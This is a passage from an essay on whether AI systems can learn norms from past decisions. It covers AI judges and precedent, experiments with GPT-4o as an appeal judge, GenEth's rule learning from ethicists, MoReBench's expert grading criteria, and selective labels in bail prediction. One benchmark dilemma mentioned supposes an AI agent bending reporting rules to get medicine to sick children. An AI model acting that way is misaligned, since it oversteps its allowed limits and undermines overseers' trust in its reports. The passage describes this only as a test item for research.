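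### If the model were as able as a judge

Valvoda and colleagues maintain that some objections would remain even if a system could do everything a human judge can. Those are the objections to test, because building better models cannot refute them.

Suppose a system could recognise when a precedent does not fit, and when one has become indefensible, as reliably as a good judge does. There would be no reason to expect it to freeze the law, because it would be able to change the law well. The objections that Valvoda and colleagues call inherent are mostly about other things. They fear that automation would concentrate power, which is now spread among the holders of England's 3,174 judicial posts across the country, who can check one another. They also fear that people affected by a ruling would not know whom to hold responsible for it. Finally, they point out that judges have to live under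 the rules they make, whereas a system's administrators would be much less exposed to its decisions.

They also worry about the opposite problem, that the law would change too easily. A fast automated system would quickly create and apply new precedents, leaving less time for anyone to challenge a bad one.

Concentrated power could still freeze the law. Judges often discover that a rule is bad because some of them refuse to extend it, others disagree, and a higher court has to choose. If one system decided every case, its rulings might all be competent, but this disagreement would not arise. Valvoda and colleagues mention a proposal to automate only the lower courts and let human judges hear the appeals, so that experienced people continue to develop precedent. Human judges would keep the power to overrule, but they would no longer see questions that several lower-court judges had answered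 differently.

Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman, in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), describe another way the law could become fixed. They distinguish equitable justice, in which judges exercise moral discretion in each case, from codified justice, which favours standard rules over discretion. They expect AI adjudication to draw lawyers and the public towards codified justice because it is efficient and at least looks impartial. They also worry that its dependence on data could insulate the legal system from change. Rules would become fixed because people stopped wanting judges to depart from them, however capable the machine was. Because this is a prediction about people's attitudes, establishing it requires evidence about how people respond to such systems, rather than arguments about the nature of machine learning.

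### Right outcomes without reasons

Two other arguments concern how a system reaches its answer. *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism* (Pasquale and Cashwell, 2018) criticises a well-known study by Aletras and colleagues, who reported 79% accuracy in predicting decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. Their program looked for short sequences of words that went with a finding that a state had violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Pasquale and Cashwell object that the program was not really predicting anything, because its input included a summary of the facts that the Court wrote for the judgment.

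These critics also object more generally that such researchers treat judges' decisions like the weather. A forecaster with enough records might predict a storm's path without understanding storms, and the program similarly predicts decisions from briefs while ignoring the reasoning that connects them. For cases about private and family life, the most predictive group of words included "son", "result" and "russian", none of which is a reason to find a violation. If the Court used the program to choose which applications to hear first, it might give Russian applicants priority over Polish ones.

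Lawyers have good reason to predict rulings, since a client deciding whether to sue needs to know what the judge is likely to do. In 1897 Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, described the law itself as prophecies of what courts will do. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered in 1961 that the law cannot look this way to a judge. A judge deciding how to rule does not want a forecast of her own ruling. The complaint about storms is therefore a weak objection to lawyers who predict rulings, but a strong one to a court that uses such a forecast to decide.

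Pasquale and Cashwell's example is a crude program that picks up on the wrong words, but Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, tries to show that no improvement in accuracy would be enough. He imagines a world in which patterns in existing texts completely determine later texts, and a "syntax monster" that can therefore predict every judgment word for word. People make the monster a judge, and it rules that Tom should pay Chris ten shillings, exactly as a human judge would have done. When Tom asks why, the only true answer is that certain patterns of letters occurred in certain documents. That answer offers no justification at all, so Tom can reasonably dismiss the ruling.

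Ebrahimi Afrouzi points out that people expect a judgment to have a moral or legal basis but don't expect this of a forecast, so an economist's forecast would be just as useful if it came from the monster. He concludes that AI systems that work by correlation cannot give valid legal decisions in any desirable legal system, even if they never make a mistake.

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh has argued that an AI judge need only give persuasive reasons for its ruling. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that those reasons would not be the basis of the ruling, and that the basis matters most when several outcomes are defensible. In such cases, people accept the result partly because the court reached it by weighing reasons. If a human judge had to rethink every case to supply a proper basis, the AI judge would be redundant.

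The monster would not freeze the law, because it would predict every case in which a human judge would have overruled something. The argument therefore differs from the others, and it depends entirely on the premise that a system built by statistical methods cannot decide on the basis of reasons. Ebrahimi Afrouzi grants that such a system might understand its own judgments, and he does not deny that computers can engage in moral reasoning. When critics object that human judges are also just physical processes, he answers that they have confused two levels, because people weigh reasons even though their neurons do not. A defender of AI judges can likewise reply that statistics describe how training shaped the model, and that any weighing of reasons occurs at a higher level. Ebrahimi Afrouzi holds that computation, unlike thought, is nothing more than what happens in the circuits. He may be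 right, but the thought experiment cannot show it, because he stipulates that the monster can use only correlations.

### When a language model decided an appeal

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, tested how OpenAI's GPT-4o would behave as an appeal judge. They used an experiment that Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, had run with 31 US federal judges and 91 students from elite American law schools. Participants had to affirm or reverse a conviction, using materials from a real war-crimes case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The case had four versions, which varied whether the defendant came across as sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether precedent supported affirming or reversing.

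The judges' decisions were strongly associated with sympathy but not with precedent. The students and GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern. *Judge AI*, a November 2026 text on the experiment, reports that precedent made a statistically significant difference to how often GPT affirmed (p < 0.01), while sympathy did not. The human judges often affirmed when precedent favoured reversal, and reversed when it favoured affirmance.

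The experiment split 31 judges across four versions, only about eight per version, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of precedent on judges. The difference between judges and students is better supported, since Spamann and Klöhn strongly reject the hypothesis that the two groups decide alike.

Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that another language model drafted and they edited, reports that they asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. Its answers still followed precedent and treated sympathy as legally irrelevant. The summary attributes this to the model's architecture, but the evidence doesn't establish that, because training the model differently might have worked even though changing its instructions did not.

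These results complicate the claim that a model trained on judgments is a model of judges. A model trained only on the outcomes of the 31 judges' decisions would have learned to favour sympathetic defendants. GPT-4o learned from text, and judges give legal reasons in their opinions. In his 2026 lecture, Posner called these reasons the "official story" of the law, and said that models learn it without access to the motives behind the decisions. If he is right, GPT-4o learned the norm that judges profess rather than the one they follow. The experiment does not test this explanation, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so later models may behave differently.

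The lecture also covered a follow-up on choice of law, the question of which jurisdiction's law applies to a dispute. Human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the AI models applied the governing rules consistently and without mistakes.

Models look less rigid when the law leaves more room for argument. In *Judge Dread?*, Suttle (2026) describes an experiment with David Lillis on real appeals that had divided the judges in Ireland, England and Wales, and the United States. Four language models of varying quality wrote arguments for each side, and 20 models or model set-ups acted as judges, in 24,000 runs. The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so that no advocate could keep winning just by having the better case. The stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time in a typical pairing, and between 63% and over 90%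 when the strongest faced the weakest. So these models were not simply repeating an answer fixed by past cases. But a model that is swayed by the better advocate will mostly change the law in favour of people who can afford one, and nobody yet knows whether human judges are any harder to sway.

### Whether strict adherence to precedent is a fault

Posner and Saran think GPT-4o's strictness is a fault, because human judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome. They also argue that GPT-4o decided much as students did, so it must be a worse judge than professionals unless students are better judges too. This second argument is weak, because students may be worse than judges at most of the job but better at ignoring a defendant's personal appeal. Spamann and Klöhn call the effect of sympathy a bias.

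Pasquale and Cashwell ought to side with GPT-4o on this point, since they insist that irrelevant factors should not influence decisions. Valvoda and colleagues have reason to give a divided answer. They regard consistency as a basic principle of law, especially for lower courts, whose judges must apply the rulings of higher courts. Norton's court is required to follow precedent strictly, but doing so could be a serious fault in a supreme court that has to decide whether an old rule should survive. On Bench-Capon's view, the answer depends on whether the new case had a feature that justified distinguishing the precedent, and the defendant's likeability hardly counts as one. For Ebrahimi Afrouzi, how closely the model follows precedent makes no difference, because even a perfect record would not give its rulings the right basis.

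The judges in the experiment departed from precedent, but their kind of departure does not keep the law from freezing. When a court distinguishes or overrules a precedent, it gives a reason that later courts can adopt or reject. A judge who reverses a conviction because she likes the defendant leaves the old rule unchanged, and her decision will not help the next defendant if he is less likeable.

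## The view that decisions chosen by experts already carry a norm

Defenders of learning from experts argue that ethicists' verdicts already contain an "ought". When an ethicist reads about a patient who refuses treatment and concludes that the nurse ought to accept the refusal, she is judging what the nurse should do, not describing what nurses usually do. Defenders argue that a model trained on such verdicts, unlike one trained on a record of a grant panel's refusals, starts from judgments about what people should do, so nobody has to derive a norm from facts about behaviour.

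This view is partly right. An ethicist's verdict is normative, but the training file records only that the ethicist gave it, so a user of the model still needs a bridge premise to get from that fact to a norm. Here, the premise is that qualified experts who agree about a case are probably right. This is easier to accept than the premise that whatever a panel did was right, because the ethicists are at least trying to answer the user's question.

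Anderson and Anderson (2014), a computer scientist and a philosopher, give the most detailed version of this defence in *GenEth*. They hold that ethicists agree on which features matter and what to do in many particular cases. They expect agreement to be easier on how machines should treat people than on how people should treat one another. They think machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree. According to Great Bend Tribune's *Will your family robot share your family's values?*, academics who deny that there are universal moral standards oppose this position, as do researchers, such as those behind the Moral Machine, who look for standards in popular consensus.

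### How GenEth turns verdicts into a principle

GenEth is a program that takes an ethicist's verdicts on cases and searches for a rule that fits them. The ethicist first names the features that matter, and each feature gives rise to a duty. In the example of a car that can take control from its driver, the duties are to prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people. Each possible action then gets a positive rating for each duty it satisfies and a negative rating for each duty it violates.

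In one case, the driver keeps drifting in and out of the lane on an empty road. The last two duties get a zero for both actions, and the other ratings are as follows.

| Duty | Take control | Leave the driver in control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent collisions | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stay in lane | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Respect autonomy | −1 | 1 | −2 |

The verdict is that the car ought to take control, so GenEth subtracts the worse action's ratings from the better action's and stores the differences, (0, 2, −2), as a positive case. It also stores the reverse, (0, −2, 2), as a negative case, in which the first action is the wrong choice.

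GenEth looks for a rule made up of clauses, each of which sets a minimum for some of the differences between two actions. One action is preferable to the other if the differences reach all the minimums in at least one clause. GenEth finds the clauses by inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules instead of numerical weights. It starts with minimums so low that every comparison passes, then raises them until no negative case passes. If a positive case now fails too, it adds another clause that the positive case passes.

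Anderson and Anderson first entered a case in which the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object. The two actions differ only on autonomy, and the verdict is to leave the driver alone, so the differences are (0, 0, 2). From this GenEth learned to prefer an action whose autonomy difference is at least −1. The drifting driver was a counterexample, because taking control was right there despite an autonomy difference of −2. GenEth revised the rule, so that an action is now preferable if

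- its lane difference is at least −1 and its autonomy difference is at least −1, or
- its lane difference is at least 1.

The drifting case satisfies the second clause, and its reverse satisfies neither. That is, the car should leave the driver in control unless taking over would keep it in its lane.

If two cases have identical ratings but opposite verdicts, a model that minimises squared error would return 0.5. GenEth instead detects a contradiction, and the ethicist has to find a feature that separates the cases, rate them more finely, or change one of the verdicts.

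After six cases, the rule had five clauses and fitted all six verdicts. One clause makes an action preferable whenever it is better by at least 1 on staying in lane, regardless of the other differences. None of the six cases involved a driver who swerves out of the lane to miss a pedestrian. In that case, steering the car back might be better by 2 on staying in lane and worse by 2 on preventing harm. Steering back would then satisfy the lane clause, and allowing the swerve would satisfy a clause about harm. Each action would be preferable to the other, which in GenEth means that they are equally good.

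No ethicist had judged that hitting a pedestrian was as good as missing one. Anderson and Anderson accept that six cases are too few to settle the rule and expect more cases to refine it, and adding this one would correct the mistake. But the ethicists judged only the six cases, so the answer to the seventh came from the search procedure, which favours general rules. Even if the training labels carry a norm, that norm does not automatically extend to new cases.

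### Testing the principle on other ethicists

To test GenEth's rules, Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about assisted driving, search and rescue, reminding patients to take medication, and whether a health worker should press a patient who has refused treatment. The ethicists' answers matched the program's in 123 of 140 cases, about 88%, and the majority chose the program's answer on every question.

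The figure slightly overstates outside agreement, because one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed 95 times out of 112 (85%). About 60% of the questions used cases that GenEth had trained on. On those, the outsiders' agreement mostly shows that they accepted the verdicts used in training. Only about 11 questions tested whether the rules worked on new cases.

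Still, random choices between two actions would have matched the program only about half the time, so the result somewhat supports the claim that ethicists agree about cases like these. The ethicists disagreed most about the patient who refuses treatment. This also fits what Anderson and Anderson expected, since the question is about how one person should treat another.

### Approving the rule as well as the cases

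*Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) applies inductive logic programming to a customer-service chatbot. A company's code of ethics may require honesty without settling whether a particular sales pitch is honest, so a trainer types in sample exchanges, records facts about each answer and marks which answers are unethical.

In their example, the chatbot first recommends a product, without evidence, as a healthy way to lose weight. The trainer marks this as unethical, and the program forms the rule that all answers are unethical. When the trainer accepts an answer backed by evidence, the program narrows the rule to answers without evidence. The chatbot then warns that customers will get fat without the product, which plays on their emotions and spreads a false belief. The trainer rejects this answer but accepts another that plays on emotions without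 spreading a false belief. The program's rule is now that an answer is unethical if it lacks evidence or spreads a false belief.

At this stage the chatbot may frighten customers to any degree, as long as what it tells them is true and supported. Yet Dyoub and colleagues write that it is unethical to evoke fear or sadness to manipulate customers. The trainer probably had a milder appeal to emotion in mind when accepting the fourth answer, but the program had only one term for both mild and frightening appeals.

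An ethicist who read the rule would probably notice this. A later paper, *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020), proposes that explicit rules should guide a machine's ethical decisions. The rules should come either from competent judges or ethicists, or from a program whose output a consensus of ethicists has approved. This approval requires consensus on the rule the program produces, whereas Anderson and Anderson look for consensus on the cases it is given. Ethicists reviewing GenEth's lane clause would probably have caught its problem too, since the clause plainly leaves out pedestrians.

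Approval also strengthens the bridge premise, because users no longer have to trust the search procedure to extend the verdicts correctly. But ethicists may find it harder to agree on rules than on cases. Two of them can agree that the nurse should accept the patient's refusal, one because patients have a right to decide and the other because forced treatment does more harm than good, and still write different rules for the next patient. The method also needs a rule short enough for ethicists to read, such as one with five clauses, so they could not use it to check the billions of numbers in a language model.

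The proposal has not been tested much. The 2019 experiment used a small set of examples that the researchers wrote themselves. In *Towards practical ethics for AI*, Dyoub, Lisi and colleagues (2026) propose a framework that derives practical rules from experience and illustrate it with medical cases. They suggest that moral norms could evolve over time, in which case the ethicists would have to keep approving new versions.

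### When experts agree and are wrong

How much does agreement prove? Imagine five ethicists who each get 80% of yes-or-no cases right and whose mistakes are independent. If right answers are as often yes as no and all five agree, the probability that they are right is

0.8⁵ / (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵) ≈ 0.999

Now add a shared assumption that leads all five to the same wrong answer in 10% of cases. The probability falls to

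(0.9 × 0.8⁵) / (0.9 × 0.8⁵ + 0.9 × 0.2⁵ + 0.1) ≈ 0.75

A unanimous verdict was almost certain to be right before, but now it has a one-in-four chance of being wrong. The numbers are invented, but the worry is realistic, because ethicists often read the same books and train in similar departments.

Around 1960, for example, most American doctors thought it right to keep a cancer diagnosis from the patient, and within about twenty years nearly all thought the opposite. A program trained in 1960 on cases where doctors agreed would have learned to conceal the diagnosis. Defenders of this view can fairly reply that doctors are not ethicists, but then the choice of experts matters more than their agreement.

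The advice to leave contested cases to people does not solve this problem, because in 1960 the case was not very contested. The advice also has a drawback, because moral change usually begins with disagreement. The first doctors to insist on telling patients the truth would have made cancer diagnoses a contested case, and a builder who kept only agreed cases would have dropped it. The program could still have learned the old rule from other cases in which everyone thought reassurance mattered more than candour. It would then have applied that rule to cancer patients too, unless someone had set it to abstain.

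Abstaining is also not always possible. If a car does not take control, the driver stays in control, which is one of the two options the ethicists disagree about.

Anderson and Anderson have a partial answer. When ethicists disagree about a case, GenEth can show whether they see different features, rate the same features differently or give them different weights, and the ethicists can then discuss the difference. Anderson and Anderson also raise the possibility of giving each clause a degree of certainty, perhaps based on the size of the majority behind it, so that the rule would show that a minority disagreed. Both ideas keep disagreement visible, but the second would not correct an error that nobody has noticed yet.

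### Grading language models by experts' criteria

Another way to deal with disagreement is to ask experts what a good answer should consider, whatever it concludes. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*, recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, almost two-thirds of them with doctorates, to write grading criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. In some, a person wants advice, for instance on whether to force down an unappealing meal a friend made to show they care. In others, an AI agent has to act by itself, such as one that could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules.

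For each dilemma, an expert wrote at least 20 criteria and gave each a weight from −3, for something critically detrimental, to +3, for something critically important. A second expert then reviewed the list and could add or edit criteria, and the research team checked the result. This produced 23,018 criteria. A language model, GPT-oss-120b, grades each response by deciding whether it meets each criterion.

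Chiu and colleagues also checked whether the criteria favoured one side. For 30 of the dilemmas, they had some experts write a high-quality argument for one conclusion and others write one for the opposite. The average scores for the two sets were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within chance (p = 0.56). A sample of 30 could miss a small bias, but there is no sign that the experts built a preferred verdict into the criteria. So experts who disagree about what to do can still supply a usable standard.

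On average, the 14 models in the main test, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, satisfied 81% of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those on logical process, which covers how a response weighs considerations against each other. Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that much of the fault for the low score lay with the experts' criteria rather than the models' ethical reasoning.

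The benchmark's instructions required each criterion to reflect what most good responses would include, without depending on one line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check 11,450 criteria against this requirement and propose new wording for those that failed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The two models rewrote 44% of the criteria, and the average score across 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

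The rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any loosening of the criteria would raise scores. Under the new wording, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2, so the criteria hardly separate weak models from strong ones. (They did not separate them by much before, either.)

In a second, more informative experiment, Zhu and Lazar asked models to do the experts' job and write criteria for the same dilemmas. On 100 dilemmas, the lists from three leading models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of what the experts had included and added points the experts had left out. A separate comparison used dilemmas chosen because the experts seemed to have made many points of their own. On these, points made only by the models outnumbered points made only by the experts by 2.26 to 1. Nearly half of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or framing, and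 Zhu and Lazar concede that some may not be substantive moral considerations. Even so, the experts' lists look more like good evidence of what matters, which other people or even models can correct, than a final authority.

Someone also had to choose the experts. In *MoReBench*, 83% of them came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, about three-quarters were men, and none came from Africa. Using two experts per dilemma checks one person's judgment but doesn't establish a consensus of the profession. Defenders can fairly answer that every method has to choose somebody, and that critics can at least see who these experts were and repeat the exercise with others.

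Training a model without ethicists only moves the choice of norm elsewhere. *MoralReason* (2025) rewards a model for picking the action that fits a given moral theory, such as utilitarianism, so whoever picks the theory supplies the norm. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), in which a model judged its own moral arguments during training, found that training can make a model's judgments more consistent without making them better.

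### Like cases and settled practice

Judges can better answer the question of who chose them, since they hold office through a public procedure. Their rulings also have authority even when they are wrong, unlike an ethicist's opinion. So besides claiming that experts are probably right, the legal version of the defence holds that courts should treat like cases alike, and that people can plan their lives only if courts decide predictably.

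These directly answer the accomplished-fact objection, because they explain how a decision can properly count for something just because someone made it. If a charity has always paid rental deposits for families it accepts, and a family signs a lease because of this, the charity wrongs them by refusing at the last minute, even if paying deposits was a foolish policy to begin with.

But neither answer applies easily to a pattern that a model finds in old files. The grant panel never announced its approval rates for districts A and B, so nobody could have planned around them. Equal treatment is an argument against the model. An applicant from B can point out that the cases like hers are those of equally needy people in A, and that treating her like earlier applicants from B would only continue the unequal treatment. Someone has to decide which features make an earlier case like hers, because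 approval rates don't determine that.

In *The Normative Value of Legal Analytics*, Vanderstichele (2019) asks whether statistical precedent could nevertheless exist, meaning that the output of a model trained on case law would have some normative value in court. She examines nine experiments with such models. In her view, their output is *sui generis* (of its own kind) rather than law as people know it today, a fact in the case, or a secondary source such as a textbook. She argues that courts can and even should engage with it.

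The view is attractive because a thousand similar rulings suggest how the courts as a body understand the law, whereas a single ruling may be eccentric. A judge who departs from such a pattern arguably owes the parties an explanation, and a duty to engage with the pattern is much weaker than a duty to obey it. However, Vanderstichele also argues that the people who build a model put norms into it through its purpose, its design and the choices they make along the way. For example, if a programmer counts settlements as wins for the claimant, the pattern changes. A judge who gave weight to the output would then give some weight to the programmer's choices as well as to other judges' rulings.

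### What a prediction tells the judge

Bex and Prakken (2021), in *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*, conclude that a judge can learn almost nothing about the case in front of her from a program's prediction. They accept that judges have good reasons to look at what their colleagues decide. This practice assumes that if the great majority of judges would decide a case in a certain way, that decision is presumably right, which is the experts' bridge premise again. But Bex and Prakken reject the inference that an accurate program gives the normal decision and that a judge should depart from it only in special circumstances.

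A program might be right 80% of the time when it predicts that the claimant will win, as measured on old cases that its builders set aside for testing. That figure will hold for future cases only if judges keep deciding on the same grounds, the mix of cases stays the same, and the program got its answers for the right reasons.

Even then, 80% describes a class of cases, and the judge has to decide one of them. Bex and Prakken compare this to an urn with 80% red balls and 20% blue ones. If that is all you know, you should expect the top ball to be red. But if you learn that someone put in the red balls first, then the blue ones, and never shook the urn, you should expect blue. A judge who has read the file is in a similar position, because she knows far more about the case than the program's prediction.

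Suppose the program predicts a win in 1,000 cases, of which 700 are clear and 300 are hard. If it is right in all the clear cases and in 100 of the hard ones, it is right 80% of the time overall, but only a third of the time in hard cases. To know which figure applies, the judge has to work out whether her case is hard. Bex and Prakken argue that once she has done that, she can just as well ignore the prediction.

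This last step goes too far. A judge may study a case closely and still be unsure what her colleagues would decide. A prediction could then be useful evidence if the program is reliable in the cases that leave her unsure. But she has no measure of its reliability in those cases, because the builders measured it across all cases. So the argument shows that she doesn't know how much weight to give the prediction, not that it deserves none.

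Bex and Prakken reject a comparison that a defender might draw with medicine, where a doctor may consult a program that recognises skin cancer better than people do. They reply that the doctor and the program are doing the same job, and that examining the cells under a microscope settles who was right. In law, a judge decides the case, whereas the program predicts what a judge would decide, and its prediction counts as correct even when the decision is a mistake. As they put it, "Correctly predicting a decision is not the same as predicting a correct decision." The same is true of a program that predicts ethicists' verdicts, even if those verdicts are usually sound.

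Bex and Prakken do see a use for systems that explain their predictions in legal terms. The judge should then assess the explanation on its merits, as she would an article in a law journal, ignoring that a program predicted the outcome. They argued in 2021 that programs working from the text of cases could not give such explanations. Current language models can, so judges could use them in this way. But this would leave little of statistical precedent, because the thousand rulings behind the argument would add nothing to its force.

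### Fewer errors or justice in the individual case

Predictions might still make courts more consistent. Bex and Prakken point out in *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?* that requiring all judges to follow the same program would guarantee that they decide the same case the same way, but they would also all make the program's mistakes. This requirement would not guarantee that they decide similar cases alike. A program that works from patterns of words can miss a small difference in wording that matters greatly in law.

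Bex and Prakken then consider a harder possibility, that research shows judges make fewer mistakes overall when they always follow the program than when they study each case. In their view, whether judges should follow it depends on what courts are for. A bank deciding on loans wants to limit its losses over thousands of customers, so it can reasonably rely on statistics even if it misjudges some of them. A customer, however, wants the bank to consider her circumstances. If a legal system chose to minimise errors in the long run, Bex and Prakken see no objection in principle to relying on a program that achieved this. But they think most legal procedures aim at justice in the individual case, and that changing this would be a decision for legal policy.

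The conflict is real, but both sides of it concern individuals, which talk of the long run can obscure. Suppose judges get 100 of 1,000 cases wrong and the program gets 80 wrong. The program might correct 70 of the judges' mistakes but make 50 new ones, in cases with an unusual feature that it ignores. The 70 people are spared a wrong ruling, and someone who didn't know which case would be hers would prefer an 8% risk of one to a 10% risk. The 50 have a special complaint, however, because the decisive fact was in the file and nobody considered it. Letting judges overrule the program would help the 50 only if judges could tell them apart from the 70, and Bex and Prakken warn that combining predictions with the particulars of a case might lose the gain in accuracy.

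This assumes that someone can count the mistakes. No independent test, like looking through a microscope, can show whether a ruling was correct. Researchers would need people they trusted to reread the 1,000 files and decide how each case should have come out before they could say that the program made 80 mistakes and the judges 100. The argument for following a model of past rulings would then depend on new judgments from experts, and on the reasons for trusting those experts.

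## What a recorded decision measures

A past decision is good evidence of what ought to be done only if the people who made it were trying to answer that question and the label mostly reflects their answer. If the grant panel refused applications from district B because the money had run out, those refusals are not good evidence that the applications ought to have been refused. Even when people judge the same object under the same rule, their answers depend on how the researcher asks the question.

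### Marking facts and judging violations

A school that wants a program to enforce its dress code could ask people to label photographs with plain facts, such as whether a skirt is short, and have the program treat every short skirt as a violation. This seems objective because the labellers never judge anyone. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether this method gives the same answers as asking people directly whether an outfit breaks the rule. They strongly suspected that builders routinely train on factual labels this way, but found only a few disclosed examples, including a dress code for construction sites and rules for online exams.

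They invented four codes. Each listed three features, any one of which was enough for a violation.

| Code | Features that break it |
|---|---|
| Clothing at an office or school | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt |
| School meals | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive |
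| Comments on a forum | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar traits; threats; obscene language |

For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments. Twenty people marked which features each item had, without seeing the rule, and the researchers worked out from each person's answers whether the item broke the rule. Another 20 people read the rule, judged whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their judgment. This produced 40,000 judgments per code in each condition.

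Under all four codes, the share of labellers whose answers amounted to a violation was higher among those who marked features than among those who judged directly whether the rule was broken. The difference was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points for clothing and comments.

Part of this could be arithmetic, because ticking any one of three features makes an object a violation. If people wrongly ticked each feature 10% of the time, independently, about 27% of objects with none of the features (1 − 0.9³) would be marked as violations. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the people who marked features also ticked 11 of the 12 individual features more often than the people who judged violations did.

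The gap was generally wider for contested objects, meaning those with at least 20% disagreement among the labels built from features. The two groups gave significantly different answers on 37.8% of all meals and 63.3% of contested ones. They differed significantly on only 3.5% of comments, which is weak evidence about individual comments because a test at the 5% level can flag that many by chance. The evidence that the two groups judged comments differently comes from the average over all 2,000.

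Someone who pictures a beach might have a different idea of high skin exposure from someone who pictures an office. To test whether missing context explained the difference between marked features and direct judgments, the researchers ran a third condition in which labellers still marked features but knew the purpose, for example whether clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting". Their answers still differed significantly from direct judgments under every code. For meals and dogs, the added context made no significant difference.

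Balagopalan and colleagues then trained image and text models on each set of labels and tested them against direct judgments of new objects. The models trained on feature labels were less accurate and more often predicted violations where there were none. Accuracy fell about as much as it does from adding 20% to 40% noise to the labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. These models are small and old by current standards, but a better model would not remove the problem, because it would reproduce the labels more faithfully, including their harshness.

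### Why the answers might differ

The researchers suggest that people attach different costs to the two kinds of mistake. Wrongly calling a skirt short is just a bad description, whereas wrongly accusing its wearer could harm her. Let p be how likely a person thinks it is that the skirt counts as short, F the cost of a false accusation and M the cost of missing a violation. She does better to find a violation only if the expected cost of missing one, p × M, is greater than the expected cost of a false accusation, (1 − p) × F. This happens when

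p > F / (F + M)

If a false accusation is as bad as a missed violation, the threshold for calling a violation is 0.5. If it is twice as bad, the threshold rises to about 0.67. Someone who is 60% sure would then mark the skirt as short but would not call it a violation. The experiment did not measure how bad people considered each error, so this explanation is only plausible.

If this is right, direct judgments contain a benefit of the doubt that nobody wrote into the rule, and a program that combines factual labels with the rule would lose it. That partly supports people who want to learn from experts, but it also means that a label depends on the decision maker's threshold. A criminal court should acquit a defendant who is probably guilty if reasonable doubt remains, so a developer who used acquittals as labels for "did not do it" would misread them. So would one who used them to decide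 civil claims, where the standard of proof is lower.

The experiment shows that models trained on factual labels are harsher than people. It doesn't show that the models are wrong, because whether people are too lenient is a normative question. Balagopalan and colleagues count direct judgments as the correct answers because the aim is to automate the judgments people reach. A strict headteacher could reply that the code forbids short skirts and that the lenient labellers failed to apply it.

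The results also do not show how experts would behave, because all the labellers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and the researchers did not test historical rulings. A judge who has applied a rule for twenty years may be better than a crowdworker at keeping the facts separate from the verdict, or she may be more aware of how a verdict affects people. The researchers also chose objects that arguably had at least one forbidden feature, so the gap could be a different size in an ordinary sample.

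Some newer datasets keep the two kinds of answer separate. *NoRA* (2026) concerns what a person should do next in a scene filmed from their point of view. Its annotators listed 5 to 10 descriptive facts, avoiding words such as "rude". Factual labels can also work well. In *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (2026), one annotator judged whether clips warranted review, and the answers matched existing labels for violence on all 48 clips the annotator felt able to decide. The sample is small, but the result fits the explanation that people give the benefit of the doubt when a judgment would accuse someone, since sending a clip for review accuses nobody.

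### Outcomes that earlier decisions hide

A builder could try to avoid these difficulties by using later events as labels instead of the expert's decisions. In bail cases, for example, the target could be whether the defendant misses a court date rather than whether the judge releases him. But if the judge detains him, no one learns whether he would have appeared. Earlier decisions therefore determine which cases have labels, which researchers call the selective labels problem.

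Take 100 invented defendants whose recorded features are identical. A judge releases 70 of them, and 14 of those miss court, which is 20%. If q is the unknown share of the other 30 who would have missed court, the rate for the whole group is

0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × q

The share of all 100 defendants who would miss court if released could be anything from 14% to 44%, depending on q, the share among the 30 who were jailed. If the judge chose whom to jail at random, q is about 20% as well. But if she jailed the defendants who told her they were planning to leave the state, q is much higher, and a model trained on the 70 released defendants will underestimate the risk for people like them. Files on another million released defendants would not reveal q. A builder could make the error worse by entering "did not miss court" for everyone in jail, because the model would then treat the judge's decision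 to jail people as evidence that they were safe to release.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a more general version of this result. When judges see things that the data omit, researchers can get only a range of answers unless they make further assumptions. They can get a single answer by assuming that, among people with the same recorded features, judges' choices were unrelated to how those people would have behaved if released, and that everyone had some chance of release. Neither assumption is easy to check. *Hidden Tails* (2026) derives similar ranges for the risk of very bad outcomes. It also gives a way to choose which missing outcomes are most worth collecting.

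### Predicting the judge and predicting the defendant

The best-known attempt to address this problem is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail in New York City by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues. It used about 758,000 cases from 2008 to 2013 in which a judge decided whether to release someone before trial. New York law at the time required judges to consider only whether the defendant would return to court. The researchers trained an algorithm on released defendants to predict who would miss a court date, using the current charge, criminal record and age, but not race.

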